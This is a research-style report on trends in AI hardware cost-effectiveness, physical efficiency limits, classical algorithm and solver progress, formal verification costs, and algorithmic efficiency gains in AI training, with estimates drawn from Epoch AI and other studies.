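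Grace called the finding tentative, and her data had obvious problems. Recent prices were often lower than the old trend predicted, even though the new trend was slower, which suggests that the two trends were based on different measures. She also pointed out that an error of half an order of magnitude hardly matters in a record covering ten or fifteen orders, but can hide several years of recent progress. Even if the slowdown was real, it may have been temporary. In Nordhaus's data, a tenfold fall in price took almost eleven years at the 1975–1985 rate, but three years at the 1985–1995 rate.

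### AI chips

The most current estimate for AI chips comes from *Trends in AI*, a page that the research institute Epoch AI updates regularly. The November 2026 edition estimates that performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, while the April 2026 edition estimated 1.37x a year. Over ten years, performance per dollar would rise 54-fold at the November rate and 23-fold at the April rate. An earlier Epoch estimate, in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, was lower still and would give a 14-fold rise.

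The April figure probably came from an older method, in which Epoch AI compared leading data-centre GPUs at their release dates. It divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a price index specific to the data industry.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is instead based on purchases in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It covers 24 chips from makers including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, weighted by spending. It uses the price of the chip or module without the server, adjusted for consumer price inflation. Performance is the peak speed on the specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a speed gain that comes only from less precise arithmetic doesn't count as an improvement.

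The new estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, because most buyers were still choosing Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Someone measuring the trend in mid-2024 might have concluded that progress had almost stopped, but a year later they might have expected a doubling every year. We calculate from Epoch's spending figures that performance per dollar rose only 2 or 3 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when most of the switch to Blackwell was complete.

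Three years of data cover little more than one such switch. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval is 1.36x to 1.66x a year, which barely includes the April figure and compounds to between 22x and 159x over a decade. A forecast needs an even wider range to allow for future shocks.

The change in method may matter as much as the change in period. Epoch says Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, this is also 1.49x a year. This compares only two chips, but it suggests that the newer method would give a faster rate than 1.37x over a longer period too.

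Average performance per dollar also changes when buyers switch suppliers, even if no chip improves. Epoch counts Nvidia chips at their selling price and Google's chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made, so Google's look cheaper. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, offers about a third of the performance per dollar of an H100.

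Cheaper chips reduce the dollar cost of running a safety filter, but the filter still adds the same percentage to the cost of each answer.

### Why capacity grows faster than efficiency

Performance per dollar, energy efficiency and total computing capacity all describe progress in hardware, but capacity grows much faster because it also depends on how much people spend:

growth in capacity = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

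We calculate from Epoch's sales data that quarterly spending on the 24 chips rose from $15.5 billion to $60.1 billion between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025, a factor of 3.9, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.6. Buyers therefore got ten times as much computing power per quarter, and nearly 60 percent of the growth, measured in log points, came from spending. Epoch now estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

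*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that, in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, performance doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while hardware cost and power use each doubled every year. Performance per dollar and per watt therefore improved by only about 1.3x a year, and owners got the rest of the performance growth by buying more chips and using more electricity.

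*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar breakdown over a longer period. It estimates that compute per dollar has improved by about 1.5x a year for six decades, and that investment in AI hardware has grown by about 2.5x a year for one decade. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the 4x yearly growth the paper reports for the compute used in the largest training runs. A forecast that extends the 4x trend therefore assumes that spending will keep growing much faster than the economy. Long-range forecasts, such as the biological-anchors estimates of when human-level AI will become affordable to train, need separate assumptions about spending and hardware.

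Energy efficiency and performance per dollar can also improve at different rates. A price war among chip makers, for example, would raise performance per dollar without saving any energy. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. An earlier study of more than 4,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI cites, found that it doubled every three to four years. That study covered ordinary GPUs as well as leading ones, which may explain part of the difference.

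### Physical limits

The historical rates do not tell us how far hardware can improve. For energy efficiency, physics provides the bound. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is

*k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each one uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. The room for improvement is smaller than 250 million-fold, because an operation on a conventional chip erases many bits.

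Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before that. They use energy every time they charge and discharge a wire, and University of Cambridge's *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation* explains that, at a given voltage, designers can reduce this energy only by making the wires smaller. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates how far they can go by adding two terms:

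- Switching energy is the energy per transistor switch multiplied by the number of switches in an operation.
- Wiring energy is the capacitance per metre of wire, multiplied by the average wire length, the number of wires charged and the square of the voltage.

Every input has a wide range. For example, an operation might take anywhere from 30 to 3,000 switches. At the geometric midpoint of each range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per 4-bit operation, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The paper's average over many random draws of the inputs is somewhat lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁵. The paper then assumes that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so 16-bit operations use 16 times as much energy. This gives the 200-fold margin over the H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

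If chips keep improving at Rahman's rate of 1.40x a year, they would reach the estimated 200-fold limit in about 16 years (ln 200 / ln 1.40 = 5.3 / 0.336). Counting from the H100's release in late 2022, that would be in 2038. The table repeats this calculation for other limits and rates.

| Possible improvement over the H100 | At the 1946–2009 rate (doubling every 1.57 years) | At 1.40x a year | At Koomey's rate after 2000 (doubling every 2.6 years) |
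|---|---|---|---|
| 50x | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 200x | 2034 | 2038 | 2042 |
| 1,000x | 2038 | 2043 | 2048 |
| 1,000,000x | 2054 | 2063 | 2074 |

The date of reaching the limit is less uncertain than the limit, because at 1.40x a year, raising the limit from 50x to 1,000x delays that date by only nine years. The dates given here are the earliest for each rate, since progress would probably slow before reaching the limit.

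The last row covers technology beyond conventional chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that efficiency could improve by about six orders of magnitude in total if chips approached the Landauer limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go further. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents a reversible form of CMOS as a way forward and describes conventional designs as "fast approaching practical limits". A 200-fold margin is compatible with that description, since it amounts to fewer than eight doublings.

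Limits on energy efficiency do not directly limit price. Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing today, so chips could keep getting cheaper after they stopped getting more efficient. But electricity would eventually make up most of the cost. If it makes up 10 percent now and its price stays the same, even free chips that were 200 times more efficient would make computing only 2,000 times cheaper. At 1.49x a year, that gain would take 19 years.

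The finite supply of energy also limits total capacity. The CMOS paper calculates that a year-long training run using as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021, on chips at the estimated limit, could do about 10³⁵ operations, around ten billion times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows 5x a year, which would bring it to that level in about 14 years, by 2037. Money would almost certainly run out first, because Epoch also estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, which would raise them about 60 million-fold over the same period.

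## Classical algorithms and software verification

Most AI safety methods are software, so they will have to improve mainly through better ideas rather than better hardware. The closest precedent is the record of older algorithms, the procedures that computers follow to sort a list, search a database or plan a factory's output. Computer science also has a long-standing safety method, formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

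### How fast algorithm families improved

Claims about fast algorithmic progress used to rest on a few favourable examples. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had, but its evidence came from a single kind of program. Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, and sorted the algorithms they found into 113 families, one for each problem solved.

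They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with problem size. By this test, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent (2.4 log points) a year. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's records, fell by 0.84 log points a year.

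The results depend on the problem size, *n*, such as the number of items in a list. Sherry and Thompson calculated each family's rate at three sizes and compared these rates with the growth in scores on a standard processor benchmark between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size | Median improvement in a year | Log points | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 0.06 | 18% |
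| 1 million | 15% | 0.14 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 0.25 | 43% |

For problems with a thousand items, the median algorithm family improved about as fast as the median technology in the cost records. It improved faster than hardware only when problems reached about a trillion items.

### Why the gain depends on problem size

One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of *n* positive and negative numbers. The obvious method adds up every run, which takes roughly *n*³ steps. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977, and within two years he and Michael Shamos had found faster methods. In 1982, Jay Kadane found one that reads the list once, in about *n* steps.

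The gain from the first method to the last is *n*³/*n*, or *n*². Suppose a computer does a billion steps a second.

- With 1,000 numbers, the old method takes 10⁹ steps, or one second, and Kadane's takes a millionth of a second. The gain is a million-fold, but few users would notice it.
- With 1 million numbers, the old method takes 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years, and Kadane's takes a thousandth of a second. The gain is a trillion-fold.

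For comparison, the Computing Community Consortium (2024) quotes Thompson's co-worker Jayson Lynch as putting the gain from hardware over 30 years at about 30,000-fold.

Other problems gain less. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, Sherry and Thompson report a 15-fold gain with 100 items and a roughly 4-million-fold gain with 100 million. Some methods for training AI models also seem to gain more at larger scale.

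The trillion-fold gain overstates the practical benefit of Kadane's algorithm, because it compares the algorithm with a 32-year computation that nobody would have run. In practice, the algorithm made a million-item problem feasible.

Sherry and Thompson's measure also ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 100*n* steps counts the same as one that takes *n*. This can be misleading, since a 1990 method for multiplying matrices has such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented it. They therefore reconstructed the actual step counts for 65 percent of the algorithm families and found nearly identical gains. They warn that the remaining families could be different, because the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count and their constants may be larger.

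### Steps instead of curves

Hardware improved fairly smoothly, while algorithms improved in large, rare steps. For the maximum subarray problem with a million numbers, algorithms improved by an average of about 250-fold a year between 1977 and 1982. A forecast that extended this trend would have been wrong. No such improvement has happened since, and none can, because any correct method has to read every number.

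Progress on a single algorithm is better described by how often it improves. Between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm that took about *n*³ steps had a 1.55 percent chance per year of improving to *n*², or about 14 percent over a decade. The chance of improving from *n*² to *n* was 0.5 percent per year, or about 5 percent over a decade.

Improvements have also become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical optimum, that the easy discoveries were gone, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. Their data exclude approximate methods, which limits the comparison with AI safety because a filter that catches most harmful requests, for example, is approximate and has no proven optimum.

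### Six fields of software

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, measured performance directly, so she could include approximate methods. She looked at logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. In many of these fields, the performance gains from software were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

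Some of Grace's measures do not convert into an improvement rate. For instance, the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the later records also used about 10,000 times as much computing power. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking steeply. Grace warned that this depends on the unit, since one more percentage point is worth more to a system that is already 90 percent accurate than to one that is 30 percent accurate. AI Impacts later added a note that machine learning had progressed much faster since 2013, a speedup that extending the accuracy trend would not have predicted.

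In Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which problems are chosen. A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true, and engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by an average of 19 percent a year, or 0.21 log points. Times improved by 9 percent a year on problems that had taken under a second, and by 24 percent on those that had taken over 100 seconds.

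Another researcher had collected a different set of problems to illustrate fast progress. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a fall of 1.7 log points a year, though the hardware he used is unclear. Another problem in the set remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year. Grace recommends relying on competitions and on problems chosen before progress occurred. She also expects easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones, which is a reason to expect safety test scores to improve faster than safety itself.

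### Old solvers on new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separates software progress from hardware progress by running three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
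|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did somewhat better than old solvers on the new computer. But if a user could pick the best solver for each problem, both combinations would solve 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also suggests that the two kinds of progress depend on each other. The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. The winner of a 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the best old solver solved on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that the winner's developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Twenty years of hardware progress helped Grasp, a solver from 1996, solve only three more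 problems, 76 instead of 73.

The experiment is a limited measure of speed because it counts solved problems and so gives no yearly rate. The researchers also had to leave out the largest modern problems because they would not run on the old computer, and new solvers might have shown a bigger advantage on these.

### Optimisation solvers

Airlines, factories and power companies use mixed-integer solvers to find the cheapest plan that meets their constraints when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. Companies have sold these solvers since around 1990, so researchers can run old and new versions on the same computer.

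*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solver for each problem around 2001 with the best in 2020. Software became about 50 times faster on mixed-integer problems and about nine times faster on linear programs, the simpler case without whole-number constraints. To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues took code that had barely changed and timed it on a Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. Software and hardware gains together made solving mixed-integer problems about 1,000 times faster, which they put at about 42 percent a year in a talk on the study.

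Speedups varied widely around the average. The solution time for one problem fell from 198 seconds to 3.5, and for another from 32 hours to under three seconds. Koch and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a better algorithm first makes an unsolvable problem solvable, then software and hardware both speed it up, and once the problem is easy, only hardware helps.

Other studies found much faster software progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015. But Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that found only a 68-fold gain between a 1991 and a 2007 version of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver.

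| Study | Period | Software speed-up | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 21 years | 2x every 13 months | 0.64 |
| *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991–2015 | 780,000x | 0.57 |
| Lodi | 1991–2007 | 68x | 0.26 |
| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50x | 0.20 |

A doubling every 13 months would give about a 28,000-fold speedup in the 16 years Lodi studied, or 400 times his figure. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study treated problems that the old software couldn't solve. In tests like Lodi's, the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of problems within the 30,000-second limit. Counting an unfinished run as 30,000 seconds when it might have taken years makes the old version look far faster than it was. Koch and colleagues left such cases out of their average. They say their figures considerably underestimate progress,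 because no old solver could finish 149 of their benchmark problems within 24 hours.

Part of the difference may also be a real slowdown. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a single release in the 1990s–2010s record that added cutting planes (constraints that rule out fractional solutions) and made the solver almost ten times faster. The chart of these releases labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Developers can use up a backlog of published ideas only once, so if AI safety has a similar backlog, the first companies to apply it seriously could see a fast improvement that doesn't last.

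*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from software and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. It attributes the progress to decades of small improvements in many components. It also reports that linear programming solvers are using GPUs increasingly effectively, while none of the leading solvers used them in 2020.

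### Chess engines

The available evidence for chess comes from comparing engines on equal hardware. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent. According to Grace, chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and probably about half of that came from hardware. The best engine on an equal-hardware list in 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best engine of 2006. Nearly all of that gain came in one jump in 2008.

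Converting 256 points into a speed-up requires knowing how many points a faster computer adds, and estimates vary. If doubling the speed adds 60 points, the software gain was equivalent to about 19 times as much computing power, but if it adds 30 points, the gain was equivalent to about 370 times as much. So even in a field with excellent performance records, the efficiency gain is uncertain by a factor of about 20.

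### Does software progress depend on hardware?

Software and hardware contributed similar amounts in many fields, which is odd because programmers and chip designers do quite different work. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* considers the possibility that programmers always have plenty of decent ideas but need computing power to explore them. Faster computers would then let them test more ideas and find better algorithms.

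If this is right, these records do not show how fast methods would improve without better hardware, even when researchers test every version on the same machine. Safety research could also depend on computing power, since many ideas need experiments on large models. A shortage of it would then slow safety research down even if researchers had plenty of good ideas.

### The cost of proving software correct

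Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves that it meets its specification on all of them. Engineers write the specification in mathematical language, and a separate program checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that its 8,700 lines of C code took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and that the proof took about 20. The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as the kernel, or half a working day per line of code, assuming 220 working days in a year. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code.

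About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need six person-years of proof, or about 0.15 days per line. The safety tax would then fall from nine times the effort of writing the kernel to less than three times.

Later projects used more automation. In 2015, Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research described IronFleet, a method they used to build and verify two systems that run across several computers. The whole project took about 3.7 person-years for roughly 5,000 lines of code, or 0.16 person-days per line. Their tools passed much of the proof to an automatic solver that builds on SAT techniques, so decades of SAT research helped reduce the labor a safety method requires. The fall from 0.5 to 0.16 person-days per line in six years is an improvement of 0.19 log points a year.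 But different teams were verifying different kinds of program, so the comparison hardly shows a trend.

AI systems may lower the cost much faster. They can attempt thousands of proofs, and nobody has to trust the systems, because the proof checker rejects any proof with a mistake. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025) tested language models on writing programs together with proofs that the programs meet a given specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27 percent in Lean, where they had to supply more of the steps themselves.

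The paper also reports that success on an older Dafny test, which involves only proofs, rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. The failure rate fell eightfold, or 2.1 log points, a faster decline than for any technology in the cost records. But this is one year of data on mostly short programs, so it doesn't show what it would cost to verify something like seL4, where thousands of lines of code depend on one another.

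### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that the code matches the specification. If the specification is wrong or omits something important, a verified program can still cause harm. When an AI system writes the specification as well as the proof, someone still has to check that the specification describes what people want.

Every proof also rests on assumptions. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, but not to faults in the chip. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, on large numbers of random programs. They found errors in the parts the proof didn't cover, but its verified core had none of the errors they had found in other compilers.

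Nobody knows how to write a mathematical specification of harmless behaviour for a language model, and this is the largest gap for AI safety. Engineers can verify the software around the model, such as the sandbox that restricts which files it can open. A verified sandbox could stop a model from reading a password file, but not from giving a user dangerous advice.

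## Compute needed to train AI models

Researchers measure progress in AI training much as they do for SAT and optimisation solvers, by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most call the improvement algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

Published estimates differ widely on how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 243 at the low rate and nearly 800 million at the high one. The rate matters for any policy that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, because the policy stops working once someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

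### Image recognition

The simplest method is to choose an old result, train newer models until they match it, and compare the compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, a newer network could match it with 44 times less compute. This is an improvement of 1.7x (0.54 log points) a year, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

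Retraining models to match AlexNet's accuracy requires few assumptions, but it measures progress only at that level of performance. By 2019, the best models were far more accurate than AlexNet, and most researchers were aiming for higher scores.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its compute and data grow, and added a term for time. A simplified version is

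error = *E* + *A* × (compute × e^(*gt*))^(−α)

where *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, *A* and α set how error falls with compute, and *t* is the date in years. A model from year *t* performs as if it had e^(*gt*) times its actual compute, so *g* is the rate of algorithmic progress in log points a year.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ImageNet score halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a 2.5x reduction per year, with a range of 1.4x to 8x, which includes Hernandez and Brown's figure. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also attributes about 45 percent of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data.

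### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took the same approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They studied only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7x reduction per year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.4x, and most people round it to 3x. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's authors, updated data widened the yearly range to 1.5x to 64x.

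The interval is wide partly because training compute grew steadily over the same years in which algorithms improved, so the two are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that developers with more compute may also have better algorithms, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. In 2025, Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated 3x a year, with an interval from 2x to 40x.

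*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Across the models studied, which date from 2022 to 2025, improvements shared by all developers raised compute efficiency only 7.5x, or about 2x a year. Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, so the study concludes that compute drove most of the progress there.

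*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months: the 2024 language-model estimate, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and the 3x a year that *The Price of Progress* found for running models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei was guessing and the last figure isn't about training.

### A shared scale for many tests

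Most language-model tests become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow one test for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

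To turn capability into efficiency, they used a second equation:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability one log point of compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of *k* come from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168.

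Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Gaining that much from compute alone would take 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 log points of extra compute, or about 6 times as much. The paper's central estimate is therefore 6x a year.

The answer is very sensitive to *k*, which is estimated from just 12 models. The original Llama models give 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the high figure and trust it less, but had no strong reason to leave it out. The range across the three generations is 1x to 50x, where 1x means no progress. Their central estimate was higher, at 9x, when they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

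### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that a frontier model has already reached. It is easier to measure than progress at the frontier. To measure frontier progress directly, we would need to know how well a 2012 algorithm would have performed with 2023's compute, and nobody ran that experiment.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten tests into one index. For each of 12 score levels, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.

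The median line fell by 16x a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. The weighted average across score levels fell by 57x a year, which is the source of the 60x in the title. Rates for individual score levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and the highest rate comes from six models released within seven months. We calculate that removing that score level lowers the weighted average to about 25x, so the median seems the better summary.

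Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the results because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both models and got 44x for the weighted average and still 16x for the median, so Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overstated progress, since newer developers may tune their models to the tests and test questions are more likely to be in newer models' training data, but he agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

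Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. He and Shah also predicted the least compute needed in September 2026 to train a model that scores about as well on the Artificial Analysis index as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from a year earlier that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted 20 times less compute and Shah about 13 times less, so they disagreed much less than their argument suggested. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so a fair check would need scores on the 2025 version.

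To check the trend, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and took about a tenth of the compute to train, a reduction of roughly 40x a year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compared Qwen models trained with similar amounts of compute and found slower progress, equivalent to about 1x to 10x more compute a year, with higher rates over longer periods.

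### Removing innovations one at a time

These estimates don't show which innovations produced the gains. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (how badly it predicts text).

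| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms signals inside the network | 1.17x |
| Rotary position encoding | Keeps track of word order | 1.44x |
| Normalisation before each step instead of after | Keeps signals in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.87x |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05x |

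The gains also overlap. When the researchers replaced four modern components with older ones at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.43 times. They think an old component does worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate papers will therefore be too high.

The largest change of the period was the 2017 switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer processes all the words in a passage together. At the smallest scale tested, a modern transformer was only 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM, including the gains in the table. From other papers, the researchers estimated another factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. They put the total efficiency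 gain at under 100x, compared with the 22,000x that the 2024 language-model study implies for 2012 to 2023.

### Why most of the gain appears only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. Even in these small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.28x to 26x as the models got better. The transformer's scaling law was steeper, so each increase in compute helped it more. The researchers extended the curves to the compute of frontier models and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23x a year.

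Two innovations whose benefits depend on scale produced 2,700x of this gain, which leaves only about 2.6x for everything else. One was the transformer, and the other was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that model size and data should grow about equally. We calculate from Gundlach and colleagues' formula that this correction saves about 7 percent of compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP but makes training about seven times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP.

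The researchers have since revised the total from 6,930x to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The total depends heavily on how much steeper the transformer's curve is. If the difference in slope is 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. In every case, the two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain.

### One innovation, several yearly rates

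The revised curves can be used to work out how one innovation produces different rates of progress. Let *C* be training compute in FLOP. The loss above the lowest possible level is

- 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) for the modern transformer
- 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM

To match a transformer trained with *C*, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of roughly

9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × *C*^0.388

Suppose the switch between these two designs was the only progress between 2012 and 2023. The table spreads the gain over those eleven years.

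| Compute used to train the transformer | Extra compute an LSTM would need | Apparent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6x | 1.2x |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 91x | 1.5x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 540x | 1.8x |
| 10²² FLOP | 3,200x | 2.1x |

If a university group that trains small models and a company that trains large ones measured the same innovation, the group would conclude that algorithms had hardly improved, while the company would see its efficiency double every year. The last two rows extrapolate the curves far beyond the experiments.

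The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, so it keeps growing after the transformer's invention. If compute grows 4.2x a year, the advantage grows by 4.2^0.388, or about 1.75x a year. Comparing each new transformer with an older one of the same design shows no algorithmic progress. So a forecaster could measure fast progress relative to an old algorithm in a year when researchers found nothing new.

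A slowdown in compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability stops rising once there is too little training compute to use better algorithms. But it suggests that researchers with a fixed budget would look for algorithms that work well at small scale, as some university groups already do. Past algorithmic advances may have worked best at large scale because companies were looking for methods that worked there.

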